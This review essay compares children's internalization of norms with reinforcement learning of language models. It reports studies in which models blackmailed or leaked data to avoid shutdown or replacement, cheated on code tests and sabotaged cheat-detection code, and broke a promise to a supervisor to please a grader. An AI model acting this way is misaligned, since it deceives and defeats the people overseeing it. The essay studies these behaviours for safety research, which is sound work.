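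Engl, Riedl and Weber (2021) found a similar effect in *Spillover Effects of Institutions on Cooperative Behavior, Preferences, and Beliefs*. They had groups play two identical games and enforced cooperation in only one, and cooperation generally rose in the other too. In a 2017 version, Engl and colleagues put this spillover at up to 30–40% of the direct effect. People became more willing to cooperate if others did, but they also expected more cooperation from others, so part of the effect may be a change in beliefs.

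None of this shows that the habit lasts. Peysakhovich and Rand describe two experiments in which the rules changed so that cooperating was no longer to people's advantage. Cooperation soon fell from its initial level to a very low one, much as simple caching predicts. They reply that in ordinary life people return every day to the environment where they learned to cooperate, which renews the habit.

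### Whether intuition favours cooperation

Rand and his colleagues think such habits work through intuition. In their view, people cooperate automatically because it usually benefits them, and hold back only when they stop to think. In the Harvard experiments, the earlier environment mainly affected people who gave wrong answers to trick arithmetic questions. Wrong answers are a rough sign that someone relies on intuition. Only 31 people in the first experiment answered every question correctly, so the comparison with them is weak.

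The more direct evidence is disputed. In 2012 Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported that people contributed more to a common fund when they had to decide quickly. *Registered Replication Report* (2017) combined 21 new attempts to repeat the result. Across all participants, time pressure made practically no difference (−0.37 percentage points). When the analysis included only people who had kept to the time limits, as in the original study, those who decided quickly gave about 10 percentage points more. But about two-thirds of the people under time pressure had been too slow, and the quick ones may have been more cooperative to begin with, a problem that the analysis of all participants avoids.

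In a 2016 review of 51 studies, Rand found that encouraging people to deliberate reduced cooperation. In 2020 Amanda Kvarven and colleagues reviewed 82 experiments and found that the overall effect depended on six that told people to rely on emotion, with no clear effect in the rest. People may still carry habits over from one game to another, but there is little reason to think that hurrying them brings those habits out.

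### Reward as a message

All these models treat reward as something a learner tries to get, but parents may intend it to show a child what is right. A mother who gives her two-year-old a sweet for using the toilet probably wants him to conclude that this is the right place to go, rather than see the toilet as a source of sweets. In *Social is special*, Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) questioned the common assumption that praise and punishment work through ordinary reward learning.

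In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) asked 39 adults to train virtual dogs to follow a path into a house without entering the garden. After each step, the participant chose a response ranging from a mild electric shock to a few treats.

Suppose a participant gives 1 point for every step forward and takes away 0.5 for every step back. A dog that walks straight home in four steps earns 4 points, but one that paces up and down the path earns 5 points in twenty steps and can carry on for ever. A dog that wants only points should therefore never go home. Of the 39 participants, 36 gave feedback that a dog could exploit in a similar way.

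In three further experiments with 180 participants each, people trained computer programs that learned as they went. Some programs maximized reward, while others treated it as a clue to what the teacher wanted. Participants taught both kinds to stay on the path, but they were much more successful at getting the second kind into the house. They didn't reduce the rewards along the way any more for learners that were exploiting those rewards. The results were similar when the learner looked like a four-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet.

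If children only maximized reward, ordinary praise would often encourage the wrong behaviour. A girl whose father praises her for each toy she puts away could tip out the box and start again to earn more praise. Parents can praise in this way because children usually understand what the praise is for.

A learner who treats feedback as a message can also learn much faster. Suppose the girl thinks her father's rule is equally likely to be against grabbing or against noise. She grabs a toy quietly and he frowns. If he would frown 90% of the time under a rule against grabbing and 10% under a rule against noise, she should now be 90% sure the rule is against grabbing. With α at 0.2, one frown would move a cached value only a fifth of the way toward the value of the frown.

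Such a belief can persist after the feedback stops, because she can take her father's silence to mean that he now expects her to know. But knowing what he wants does not make her want it too. Grusec and Goodnow described this as the gap between perceiving a message and accepting it. The experiments also tested adults as teachers, not children as learners. Mott and Solomon (2025) also studied adults, and found that they expect a punishment's effect to depend on the message the recipient takes from it, even when the recipient has misunderstood it.

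### Why the capacity might have evolved

A person who follows norms even against their own interests should, other things being equal, leave fewer descendants than one who follows them only when it is beneficial. Kish Bar-On and Lamm mention proposed advantages of internalizing norms, such as resisting temptation and not having to weigh the benefits and drawbacks of every rule. The disadvantage is that people who internalize norms adapt less easily when circumstances change.

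In a 2003 model, the economist Herbert Gintis assumed that genes affect whether people can internalize norms, and that children absorb whatever their parents and society teach and cannot pick only the norms that benefit them. If norms such as cleanliness raise a person's number of surviving children by 5% and a norm of self-sacrifice lowers it by 2%, people who internalize both still have more surviving children than people who internalize neither. Self-sacrifice can then spread along with the useful norms. The argument fails if people can easily tell useful norms from harmful ones, or if they drop norms as readily as social identity theory suggests.

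In 2017 Sergey Gavrilets and Peter Richerson simulated groups whose members could contribute to joint efforts, such as defence, and punish those who did not. Each simulated person weighed material gain against the value of following the norm. Genes set the weight on the norm, and this weight began at zero but rose under a wide range of conditions. In some simulations, some people ended up ignoring the norm while others made extreme sacrifices for the group. The result depends on assuming that more cooperative groups do better and that the group's norm already favours contributing. Gavrilets and Richerson also built in the possibility of valuing a norm for its own sake, so their model addresses when evolution would favour such a motive and does not explain how a child acquires it.

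## The comparison between human upbringing and AI training, from 2022

Companies that build AI models also reward the behaviour they want and hope it will continue when nobody is scoring it. In 2022 some AI safety researchers began to argue that how people acquire values is the best available evidence about what such training produces. Critics replied that children and AI models differ too much for the comparison to hold, or that the argument is wrong about children.

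### What reward does to a language model

A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training usually has three stages. First, the model predicts the next word in an enormous amount of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct word more likely. Next, it learns in the same way from examples of good answers. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a grader scores them. The grader may be a person, a second model that predicts what people would approve of, or an automatic test, such as one that checks whether code works.

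Engineers call the score a reward, but nobody gives the model anything it could enjoy or save up. The training program uses the score to change the weights. Suppose a model has only two possible answers to a question, one honest and one flattering. It gives the honest one with probability p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z is a number that the weights determine. After an honest answer, a simple form of training makes this change:

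z ← z + α(r − b)(1 − p)

Here r is the score, b is the average score so far, and α sets the size of the step. The model's input need not include the score. If z is 0, the model is honest half the time. With α at 1 and b at 0.5, a score of 1 then raises z to 0.25 and p to about 0.56, while a score of 0 lowers p to about 0.44.

Developers usually stop changing a model's weights before they release it, whereas people go on learning. When a father stops praising his daughter for giving back a toy, the cached value of giving it back fades because she learns that the praise has ended. A model with fixed weights learns nothing lasting from unrewarded answers, so its habits cannot fade in this way. Keeping to a norm long after the rewards have ended is therefore some evidence that a person has internalized it, but hardly any evidence that a released model has.

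### Strengthening whatever led to the reward

Alex Turner, then at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and that these need not involve any thought of reward. He thought many researchers had misunderstood this and wrongly assumed that a capable AI trained by reward would come to want reward, and might seize control of whatever supplied it.

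His example is a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Just before the button press, the robot was recognizing rubbish and reaching for it, so training makes it more likely to do those things again. Later the robot may work out that the button changes its behaviour. But it has not been acting to get the button pressed, so it has no obvious reason to start pressing the button itself. It might even avoid doing so, since that could train it to care only about the button and leave the rubbish on the floor.

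Turner's argument applied mainly to simple methods like the one in the formula. He predicted that AI trained this way would not come to value reward above all else, and he denied that the definition of reinforcement learning implies that it must. But he thought reward-seeking was possible. If a robot was already thinking about the button when it picked up the rubbish, the reward would strengthen that thought too.

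### Shard theory

Turner and Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, extended this reasoning to people. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by CHAI, the Berkeley centre where Turner worked, explains that they regard values as "shards", which particular situations activate and which then influence decisions. If a woman tells a joke and her friend smiles, the smile triggers a reward in her brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led her to tell the joke. After many such events, she has a friendship shard, which affects what she does when she is with friends or thinking about them.

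The theory assumes that most of the brain's outer layer, the cortex, starts without detailed built-in knowledge and learns by predicting what will happen next and by reinforcement. Pope and Turner give the example of a baby with a pouch of apple juice. The baby happens to drink some, the sugar triggers a reward, and she becomes more likely to grab juice when she sees it. As she learns to predict her surroundings, she also starts turning around to find juice behind her. Eventually she can make plans to get juice, because she was thinking about juice when the rewards came. She knows nothing about the reward circuit in her brain, so she has not learned to plan to trigger it.

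On this theory, the effect of a reward or punishment depends on what the child is thinking about when she receives it. If the girl gives back the toy truck because the boy is crying, her father's praise strengthens her tendency to act on a child's distress, but if she gives it back to please her father, the praise strengthens her tendency to please him. This fits Hoffman's claim that explanations work by directing a child's attention to the victim. We would also expect norms to be tied to particular situations, as they were for the Iowa toddlers, who eagerly left toys alone but tidied up less eagerly.

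Shard theory is less convincing about why a norm outlasts its rewards. If reward built the girl's concern for other children, a long period without reward should weaken it. Pope and Turner answer that people protect the values they have. For example, a man who cares about his family avoids heroin because he foresees what it would do to him. But most norms persist without such deliberate protection, and a four-year-old is unlikely to plan her own moral development.

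### Upbringing or evolution

Before 2022, researchers who expected AI training to go wrong often compared it to evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but it produced people who use contraception. By analogy, a company might reward an AI for pursuing a goal and get an AI that pursues a different one.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects the comparison between evolution and AI training. He argues that evolution shaped human values only indirectly, through the brain's reward system and ways of learning, and that each person then acquired values over a lifetime. By his rough estimate, a brain making two updates a second makes about 1.2 billion in twenty years, while evolution makes one small adjustment per generation. He also objects to the idea that humans were trained in the ancestral environment and then released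 into the modern one. Modern people learn from modern surroundings, so he considers them a separate training run.

Pope argues that people and language models both learn mostly by prediction, with a smaller amount of reinforcement to direct what they have learned. Reward changes the learner in both cases, and people usually come to care about the things that accompanied their rewards, such as friends or dogs. Most would refuse to press a button that gave them endless reward but killed everyone else. An AI trained on suitable rewards might therefore also come to care about what its trainers had in mind. On the podcast AXRP, Pope added that nobody can list everything that matters about human values, so imitating the process that produces them is safer than trying to specify the result. He compared this to having a painter copy a picture, which may preserve the texture and smell of the paint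 as well as the image.

He acknowledged that children receive rewards throughout their development, while a language model usually does most of its predicting first and gets its rewards at the end.

Pope is right that upbringing resembles AI training more closely than evolution does, but even the closest available comparison can be a poor guide to AI training. His argument also assumes that children form their values mainly through reward and prediction, which his critics dispute.

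### Social drives that models lack

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain and AI safety, agrees that the brain learns by reinforcement but thinks shard theory's explanation of human decency is unsatisfying. In *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), he attributes much of that decency to an innate signal he calls Approval Reward. The signal makes a girl feel good when she and her father are paying attention to each other and he seems pleased. It then spreads to similar situations, including ones where she only imagines what he would think, so she can feel proud of leaving the truck there even when she is alone with it.

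This would supply a reward for keeping a norm after the parent stops rewarding it, which the simple learning models lack. It also implies that some of what people experience as conviction begins as imagined approval, which is close to what self-determination theorists call introjected regulation.

Byrnes does not expect an ordinary reward to have this effect on a machine. He thinks that if an engineer secretly pressed a reward button whenever a robot followed the rules, the robot would acquire something like a "desire to be noticed following the rules". The button rewards what the robot does, whereas in his theory the human brain also rewards and punishes thoughts, so a person can be ashamed of a wish she never acts on.

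The details are speculative. Byrnes presents *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, a preprint he revised in 2026, as a sketch of how innate drives could produce compassion and a sense of justice. In the discussion of his earlier post *Social drives 2* (2025), a reader pointed out that approval can keep people enforcing a norm but cannot explain why anyone started, especially when breaking the norm is as harmless as wearing unfashionable clothes. The reply proposed that social patterns first arise for other reasons and that approval then maintains them.

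The general point does not depend on Byrnes's particular circuit. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes built-in signals that direct people's attention to the faces and voices around them, which helps them learn social skills. Children also need their parents' care for many years. Self-determination theorists think relatedness, the need to feel connected to others, gives a child a reason to adopt a dull rule. Nobody has shown that a language model has this need.

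Pope answers that values cannot depend on delicate details of the reward system, because people born blind acquire ordinary human values without any of the rewards that depend on sight. The example supports this less than it seems to, because a blind child still hears her mother's voice and feels her touch, so she loses only one source of social reward. People with psychopathy are a more relevant case. If Blair is right that they react less to other people's distress and learn less from it, some parts of the reward system matter a great deal.

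A better reply is that language models learn from human writing and may copy behaviour that comes from human drives without having those drives. Byrnes accepts that language models behave to some extent as if they cared about approval. He says he does not know whether this behaviour would survive as models become more capable, and he expects the most powerful future AI to be a different kind of system.

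Personality and political attitudes are partly heritable, and critics have accused shard theory of treating the mind as nearly a blank slate. Turner replied that genes could affect how a person learns, or how strongly she feels certain rewards, without storing any particular value. That is a fair answer, but if children with different temperaments learn different things from the same discipline, as Kochanska's studies suggest, there is even less reason to assume that a model would learn what a typical child does.

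### Language, reasons and goals

Some critics think reward plays a smaller part in human values than Pope and Turner suppose. In *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023), Beren Millidge argues that values are mainly concepts people learn through language, and that reward helps connect these concepts to behaviour. For example, a girl may learn what "unfair" means from hundreds of conversations in which nobody rewards or punishes her.

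This makes children and language models more alike in one respect, since a model also learns what people mean by "unfair" from predicting text. But the resemblance is then in the first stage of training. If Millidge is right, studies of praise and punishment are less informative about where a model's values come from, and the text it learns from may matter more. A model could also describe fairness perfectly and still not act on it, much as the four-year-olds knew that stealing was wrong but expected the thief to be happy.

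People also think about why someone is rewarding them. The girl can decide that her father's praise was a bribe, or that he frowned because he was tired. In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx treats reward as evidence about what is valuable, which other evidence can overrule. For example, someone who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories, without having eaten it and felt ill. Under the training formula, however, a mistaken score of 1 changes the weights exactly as much as a deserved one. Models can reason about what a grader intended while they write an answer, but a score of 1 then strengthens whatever reasoning preceded it, including a correct guess about the grader's mistakes.

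People also adopt explicit goals, such as giving up meat, and try to bring their habits into line. In *Shard Theory*, ErisApprentice (2024) asks whether the theory is true even of humans, and finds that its emphasis on context resembles conditioning but that it leaves out this top-down influence. Pope and Turner do include planning, but in their account plans serve the shards that reward has already built. This does not easily explain how an argument could persuade someone to adopt a norm that nobody has ever rewarded her for following.

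Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, point to another difference, which arises after training. Social norms and institutions make it safe enough to delegate work to people, but AI systems do not face the same constraints. An accountant with weak scruples still has colleagues, a professional body and a reputation to consider. Some of the good behaviour of adults may therefore reflect these constraints rather than their upbringing.

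### Aiming at the score

Another objection is that training selects for high scores, which don't always go to the best work. Suppose a grader scores 100 tasks, and the best work gets the point on 95 of them, but a flattering or deceptive answer gets it on the other five. A model that always does its best work scores 95, while one that works out what the grader will reward could score 100. Training should then favour the second model, however it came to think that way.

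Turner replied in 2022 that selecting for reward also selects for anything that reliably accompanies it. If a robot gets a reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the room, training favours reaching red objects just as strongly. This reply works when reward and task coincide, but not for the five tasks on which they differ. Turner could still say that training strengthens only what a model tries. He argued that a model early in training would be no more likely to think about reward than about the colour of the wall.

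He no longer applies that last argument to language models. In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner (2025) admits that he had not appreciated how much these models learn before reinforcement learning begins. Their training text discusses reward, so their reasoning may already involve it when reinforcement learning starts. The text also describes clever AIs as trying to get reward, and the models may come to behave that way. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training will not produce a model that reliably chooses reward over finishing the task when it can have only one.

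Turner also distinguishes wanting reward from cutting corners. A model that writes the expected answers into a program, so that the program passes its tests without working, has found an unintended way to do well. It need not care about the score itself, and would not necessarily tamper with the computer that records it. Turner thinks almost all the cheating that researchers have observed is of this kind.

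Several readers questioned whether the distinction matters much. One thought that recent models do want to "solve the task", but that they understand the task as something closer to what earns reward than to what people intended. A user whose program does not work has the same problem whatever the model's motive was. The distinction matters more for predicting what a model would do with access to its own scoring system. Another reader used the comparison with people to argue against Turner that models could plausibly come to care about reward itself, much as some people become addicted to drugs. This reader suggested that other people abstain largely because drugs are a poor way to get reward.

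Others reject Turner's thesis more completely. According to the forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, the writer Gwern Branwen considers reward the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning methods. A simple training rule can also produce a model that plans, and that model could plan to get a high score. Turner's argument therefore removes a reason to be certain that models will seek reward, but gives little assurance that they won't. Finding out whether a given model does requires experiments.

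### Two meanings of "overjustification"

The selection problem gets worse when graders see only part of what a model does. In 2024 Scott Emmons and colleagues used "overjustification" to describe one result, in which an AI puts effort into making a good impression at the expense of the task. An AI that installs software might, for example, print a long record of every step to reassure the grader, although the user would prefer a short one. The paper's term does not refer to a loss of interest after a reward, so a report of overjustification in an AI model is not evidence that paying children to draw and rewarding models for answers have the same effect.

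The simple training rule could not directly produce the psychologists' effect. If a model already answers honestly 95% of the time, an above-average score makes the honest answer slightly more likely, and that likelihood does not drop later if the weights stay fixed. Reward could still change the model's reasoning from reporting what is true to saying what the grader will approve of. Both kinds of reasoning give the same answer as long as the grader approves of the truth.

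## Experiments on why trained AI models behave as they were rewarded to

To tell an honest model from one that says whatever its grader likes, researchers need situations in which the two would act differently. Psychologists who study discipline cannot start with identical children, but AI researchers can copy a model, train each copy differently and give every copy the same test. Most of the experiments date from 2025 and 2026, and companies that sell the models ran many of them.

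### Reasons and examples

In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that models from several companies sometimes did serious harm in invented office scenarios. In one, an AI handling a company's email learns that it is about to be shut down and that the man responsible is having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair unless he called off the shutdown.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to train Claude Sonnet 4 not to misbehave in three scenarios, where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. At first it misbehaved 22% of the time on average. They had Claude respond to thousands of similar scenarios, discarded the responses in which it misbehaved, and trained the model on the remaining 10,000 or so. Every example showed the right decision in nearly the same situation, yet misbehaviour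 fell only to 15%.

The researchers then generated new responses with extra instructions, such as to be open about uncertainty and to respect established rules, and removed the instructions before training. Like the earlier responses, the new ones avoided the harmful option, but they more often explained why it was wrong. Training on the best set of responses reduced misbehaviour to about 3%.

Another set of examples, with no such scenarios, showed the model advising a user who faced a dilemma, such as whether to get round a rule for a reasonable purpose. The table gives the amount of training text in tokens, which are the words and parts of words that a model reads.

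| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Good decisions in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, with ethical reasoning | 29 million | about 3% |
| More of the same, with ethical reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users about their own dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated check for misconduct. Psychologists look for this kind of transfer when they test whether a child follows a rule in a different house.

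Kutasov and colleagues' result resembles Hoffman's claim that induction does more for a child's conscience than pressure alone, though they do not mention child-rearing. The resemblance is limited, because the explanations Hoffman describes work by making a child feel bad about a victim, and nothing in the experiment shows that the model felt anything. The model also learned to write out the reasons itself rather than simply being told them, which is closer to what students did in the dissonance experiments when they had to think of arguments for a position.

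The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of reasons. Discussing moral dilemmas was not enough on its own: misbehaviour was 19% instead of 1% when the researchers skipped the last step in preparing the advice, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written account of its character. The rewriting may have improved the advice as well as the reasons for it, so the safest conclusion is that the quality of the answers mattered far more than how closely they resembled the test.

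Anthropic calls that written account a constitution. In further experiments, the researchers trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AIs behave well, and the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. Models that knew the constitution better also tended to blackmail less, though a model could in principle learn to recite it and still ignore it.

However, the models answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe. The difference persisted in Claude Opus 4.5, a later model that Anthropic released. Grusec and Goodnow described a similar gap in children between understanding a parent's message and accepting it. The comparison is loose, because a model's statements about its own beliefs may be a poor guide to what it will do.

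The benefits of the documents lasted through a later stage of reinforcement learning. But that stage rewarded harmless behaviour, so it did not test whether the values would last if training rewarded other behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training encourages cheating.

### Which value an example teaches

Examples of good conduct usually fit more than one rule, just as a child scolded by his father may think it was for grabbing or for making noise. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, a small language model, to express the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. A person might have these preferences because she likes affordable things or because she likes American things.

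Before this training, each copy had learned from documents that explained the cheese preferences. One copy's documents based them on affordability, and the other's on American culture. After the same cheese training, the affordability copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the other took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The documents had less effect without the cheese examples.

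This resembles the first step in Grusec and Goodnow's account, in which a clear explanation helps a child see which rule her parent means. The comparison, which Li and colleagues do not make, fails at the second step, where the child accepts or rejects the rule. Children often understand a parent's reason and reject it, but each copy of the model adopted whichever value its documents described. The method could presumably teach a bad value just as well.

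The researchers also tried the method on a more serious problem. They trained two larger models on short conversations, then gave each the role of a company's email assistant that discovers it may be replaced. The assistant could prevent this by leaking company data or putting an employee in danger.

| Training | Harmful behaviour, Qwen2.5-32B | Harmful behaviour, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the training | 68% | 54% |
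| Examples that included written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents explaining the principles, then examples | 5% | 7% |

The documents made a large difference to the first model but a smaller one to the second. When Li and colleagues used up to 80,000 examples with written reasoning, training the second model on these alone worked about as well as training that included the documents. Explaining the principles first greatly reduced the number of examples needed, but enough examples with reasoning could sometimes make the explanation unnecessary.

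Li and colleagues also compared three versions of a document containing the same five rules. One gave only the rules, another explained the values behind them, and the third replaced the explanations with an equal amount of more detailed rules. Both additions reduced harmful behaviour. Models sometimes reinterpreted a safety rule to justify doing harm. Qwen2.5-32B did this 20% of the time with the bare rules, 12% with the more detailed rules and 2% with the explanations. The figures for Qwen3-32B were 6%, 2% and 0%.

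This resembles the Red Cross's 2018 conclusion that rules alone are not the most reliable way to restrain soldiers. The evidence from models is more direct, since Li and colleagues could vary the explanation while holding the rules constant, but their models had nothing like a soldier's loyalty to his friends.

### An excuse for cheating

In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied what else a model learns when it earns rewards by cheating on the automatic tests that grade its code. They trained a model on documents describing ways to cheat, then used reinforcement learning to train it on programming tasks where those methods worked. Once the model learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in ways the training had not rewarded, such as sabotaging code meant to detect cheating.

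The researchers then repeated the training with a prompt stating that cheating was acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but this led to much less misconduct of other kinds. Teams led by Nevan Wichers and Daniel Tan had described this technique, called inoculation prompting, a month earlier. In one of Tan's experiments, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained with a prompt stating that it always speaks Spanish later answered English questions in English, but still in capitals. Apparently, because the prompt already accounted for the Spanish, the model learned only to use capitals.

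The result resembles human experiments on insufficient justification. The student paid $20 to call a dull task fun had an outside reason for saying so and kept his opinion. Likewise, the model with permission to cheat mostly kept its other standards. MacDiarmid's team instead compared permitted cheating to party games such as Mafia, where friends lie to each other without anyone thinking them dishonest. The Norwegian veterans of Afghanistan are also similar in some ways, because killing was an expected part of their mission and seems to have harmed them less than it harmed the peacekeepers.

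An excuse can have this effect even if the model feels no discomfort and draws no conclusions about its character. In the simple training formula from the 2022 debate about reward, the change after a rewarded answer is proportional to 1 − p, where p is how likely the answer already was. Suppose rewarding an act of cheating raises z by 0.5 × (1 − p). If the model had a 50% chance of cheating, z rises by 0.25. If a prompt has already raised that chance to 95%, z rises by only 0.025, so a smaller change carries over when the prompt is removed.

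This may explain Tan's result, but it does not fully explain MacDiarmid's, because that model did learn to cheat. In that case, permission to cheat seems to have changed what cheating implied about how to behave elsewhere. Neither result is a reason to return to the theory about people, since the large 2024 replication found that having an excuse made almost no difference to students' attitudes.

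The remedy is also only partial, according to *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), which cites later work where models trained this way still generalized badly.

A prompt used to generate training examples can also have a lasting effect, even if researchers remove it before training. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), Ariana Azarbal, Victor Gillioz and Alex Turner had a model write code with a prompt that encouraged cheating. They discarded every answer that cheated, then trained the model on the honest answers without the prompt. The model then cheated more than before. The honest answers still contained reasoning about how to pass the tests, and training apparently strengthened that reasoning along with the honest code.

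The result fits the claim, shared by shard theory and Hoffman's account of discipline, that what a learner is thinking about when rewarded or punished matters. Nobody has tested this claim as directly on children, because their thoughts are much harder to observe.

Kutasov and colleagues had used the same procedure for the opposite purpose when they removed their instructions about ethics. They also trained the model on answers in which it behaved very well, placed after a prompt that told it to stop at nothing to achieve its goals. This reduced misbehaviour more than training on such answers without the prompt.

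| Prompt during training | Answers the model learned from | Later behaviour without the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating is acceptable | Cheating | Less spread to other misconduct |
| None, after a prompt encouraging cheating had helped produce the answers | Honest | More cheating |
| None, after a prompt about ethics had helped produce the answers | Good, with ethical reasoning | Much less misbehaviour |
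| Stop at nothing | Very good | A further drop in misbehaviour |

The last result resembles Freedman's experiment, in which children who had resisted a toy while alone under a mild threat later avoided it. The formula explains the result more simply. A good answer is unlikely after a ruthless prompt, so training has to change the model more to produce one. Unlike the children, the model had not resisted a temptation, because the researchers had supplied the good answer.

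### Pleasing the grader

Even a model that has learned to give good reasons may give them because graders like them. Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, tried to measure how much this happens. They define reward-seeking by what a model does when its beliefs about the grader change. If it is honest only because it thinks honesty scores well, it should become less honest when it comes to believe that honesty scores badly.

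The researchers changed each model's beliefs by training it on invented articles, papers and textbook passages written as if a certain claim were true. Telling a model what the grader wants is a poor test, because the model may not believe the statement or may suspect a trick. The researchers made two copies of each model. One learned that the grader prefers one way of writing code and that the user, or OpenAI's leadership, prefers another, while the second learned the reverse. Both copies were then given the same programming tasks.

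The opposing preference matters. Suppose a model learns only that the grader likes a certain style, and then starts using it. It might want a high score, or it might assume that the user likes the style too. When the documents say that the user wants something else, pleasing the grader and pleasing the user require different code. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the team's shorter account, gives the measure as

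grader gap = rate when the grader likes the style − rate when the grader dislikes it

The gap is 100 percentage points for a model that always follows the grader, 0 for one that ignores both the grader and the user, and −100 for one that always follows the user.

The researchers measured the gap at several points during the training of OpenAI's o3, using copies without safety training. The gap, averaged over 14 coding tests, tended to grow as reinforcement learning went on. Gaps between other pairs of authorities, such as the user and an invented European law, changed much less, so the model had not just become more obedient to everyone.

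In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but the task then turned out to be impossible without it. The documents said either that the grader rewards finishing by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or the reverse.

| Stage of o3's reinforcement learning | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
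|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

At the early stage, the model broke its promise much less often after reading either set of documents. Højmark and colleagues suspect that any text about honesty brought promises to mind. At the late stage, the belief that the grader rewards finishing barely changed how often the model broke its promise, perhaps because the model already assumed this.

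The team checked the method on models whose motives they had reason to know. They trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, one to flatter the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, each copy favoured the party it had learned to flatter. They also tested a version of the same model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to cheat. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. A second model trained to cheat, based on Kimi K2.5, changed far less.

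Kelman's students behaved similarly when they reported a changed opinion only if a speaker with power over rewards would see it. The comparison is imperfect because the students presumably kept their private opinion throughout, while the experiment on o3 does not show whether the model had its own view about honesty that it was setting aside. Højmark and colleagues compare their model to earlier programs rather than to people. One such program was rewarded for reaching a coin at the right-hand end of a game and learned to run right instead of looking for the coin.

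The measure also cannot distinguish a model that values approval in itself from one that uses it to get something else, such as avoiding further changes to its weights. It also counts any sensitivity to the grader, even when a model has no access to its score. It therefore does not settle Turner's prediction that ordinary training will not produce a model that reliably gives up the task to get the reward. In one example, though, o3 came close to doing this, answering 4 when a user asked for a random odd number and some stray text mentioned a grader that rewarded even ones.

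*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) was the first attempt to repeat the main result, and it did not find the effect. It applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. This was one person's project on a training course, and Olmo 3 may have had less reinforcement learning than o3, or a different kind. For now, the evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes mainly from one company's model.

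### Why reward-seeking might spread

A trait can become more common in training although nobody rewards it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses an equation that George Price published in 1970 to describe natural selection. In its simplest form, it is

change in a trait's share = covariance of the trait with reward / average reward

Suppose a model writes 100 answers, half of them flattering. The grader gives a point to 30 of the flattering answers and 20 of the others, so the average reward is 0.5. The covariance, which measures how much flattery and reward vary together, is 0.30 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05. If answers become more common in proportion to their scores, the share of flattery rises by 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1, from 50% to 60%. This could happen even if the grader gave no points for flattery itself, for example because the flattering answers happened to be more accurate.

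The paper demonstrates this with a simple program that learns to choose among a fixed set of actions. Reward depended only on a hidden measure of quality, and the researchers varied how an irrelevant trait correlated with it. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. Similarly, in Gintis's model of human evolution, self-sacrifice spreads because it comes with norms that help people raise children. In his model, however, self-sacrifice harms the people who practise it, whereas an irrelevant trait in an AI's answers may have no drawback.

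Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at four organizations, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures in training make a trait more common. *Physics of RL* presents the hypothesis that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. Variety may have this effect because working out what the grader will reward can help with almost any task.

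If a model's 1,000 practice attempts are split evenly among 10 kinds of task, it gets 100 attempts at each, which may be enough to learn a separate habit for every kind. With 500 kinds, it gets only two attempts at each, but all 1,000 can strengthen the habit of thinking about the grader. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, enough variety in training can make reasoning about reward dominant even when it is very rare at first.

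This seems to conflict with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that more varied safety training improved behaviour faster in their test scenarios, though both could be true. Variety may help a model learn a general norm, but it may equally help the model learn to recognize what graders reward. A reward-seeking model would also do well in a test scenario if it predicted that its behaviour would be scored.

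In a distant human parallel, Fabes found that rewards reduced later helping mainly among children whose mothers favoured rewards. These children may have come to expect rewards for many things. However, the mothers' attitudes were not randomly assigned, and children, unlike models in training, do many things each day that nobody scores.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is only one of several motives that would lead a model to score as well as possible in training. It suggests that inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt allows cheating, may help because it lets a model with good motives score nearly as well as one that seeks reward. The model can then cheat in training without going against what its developers asked for.

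### What early training leaves behind

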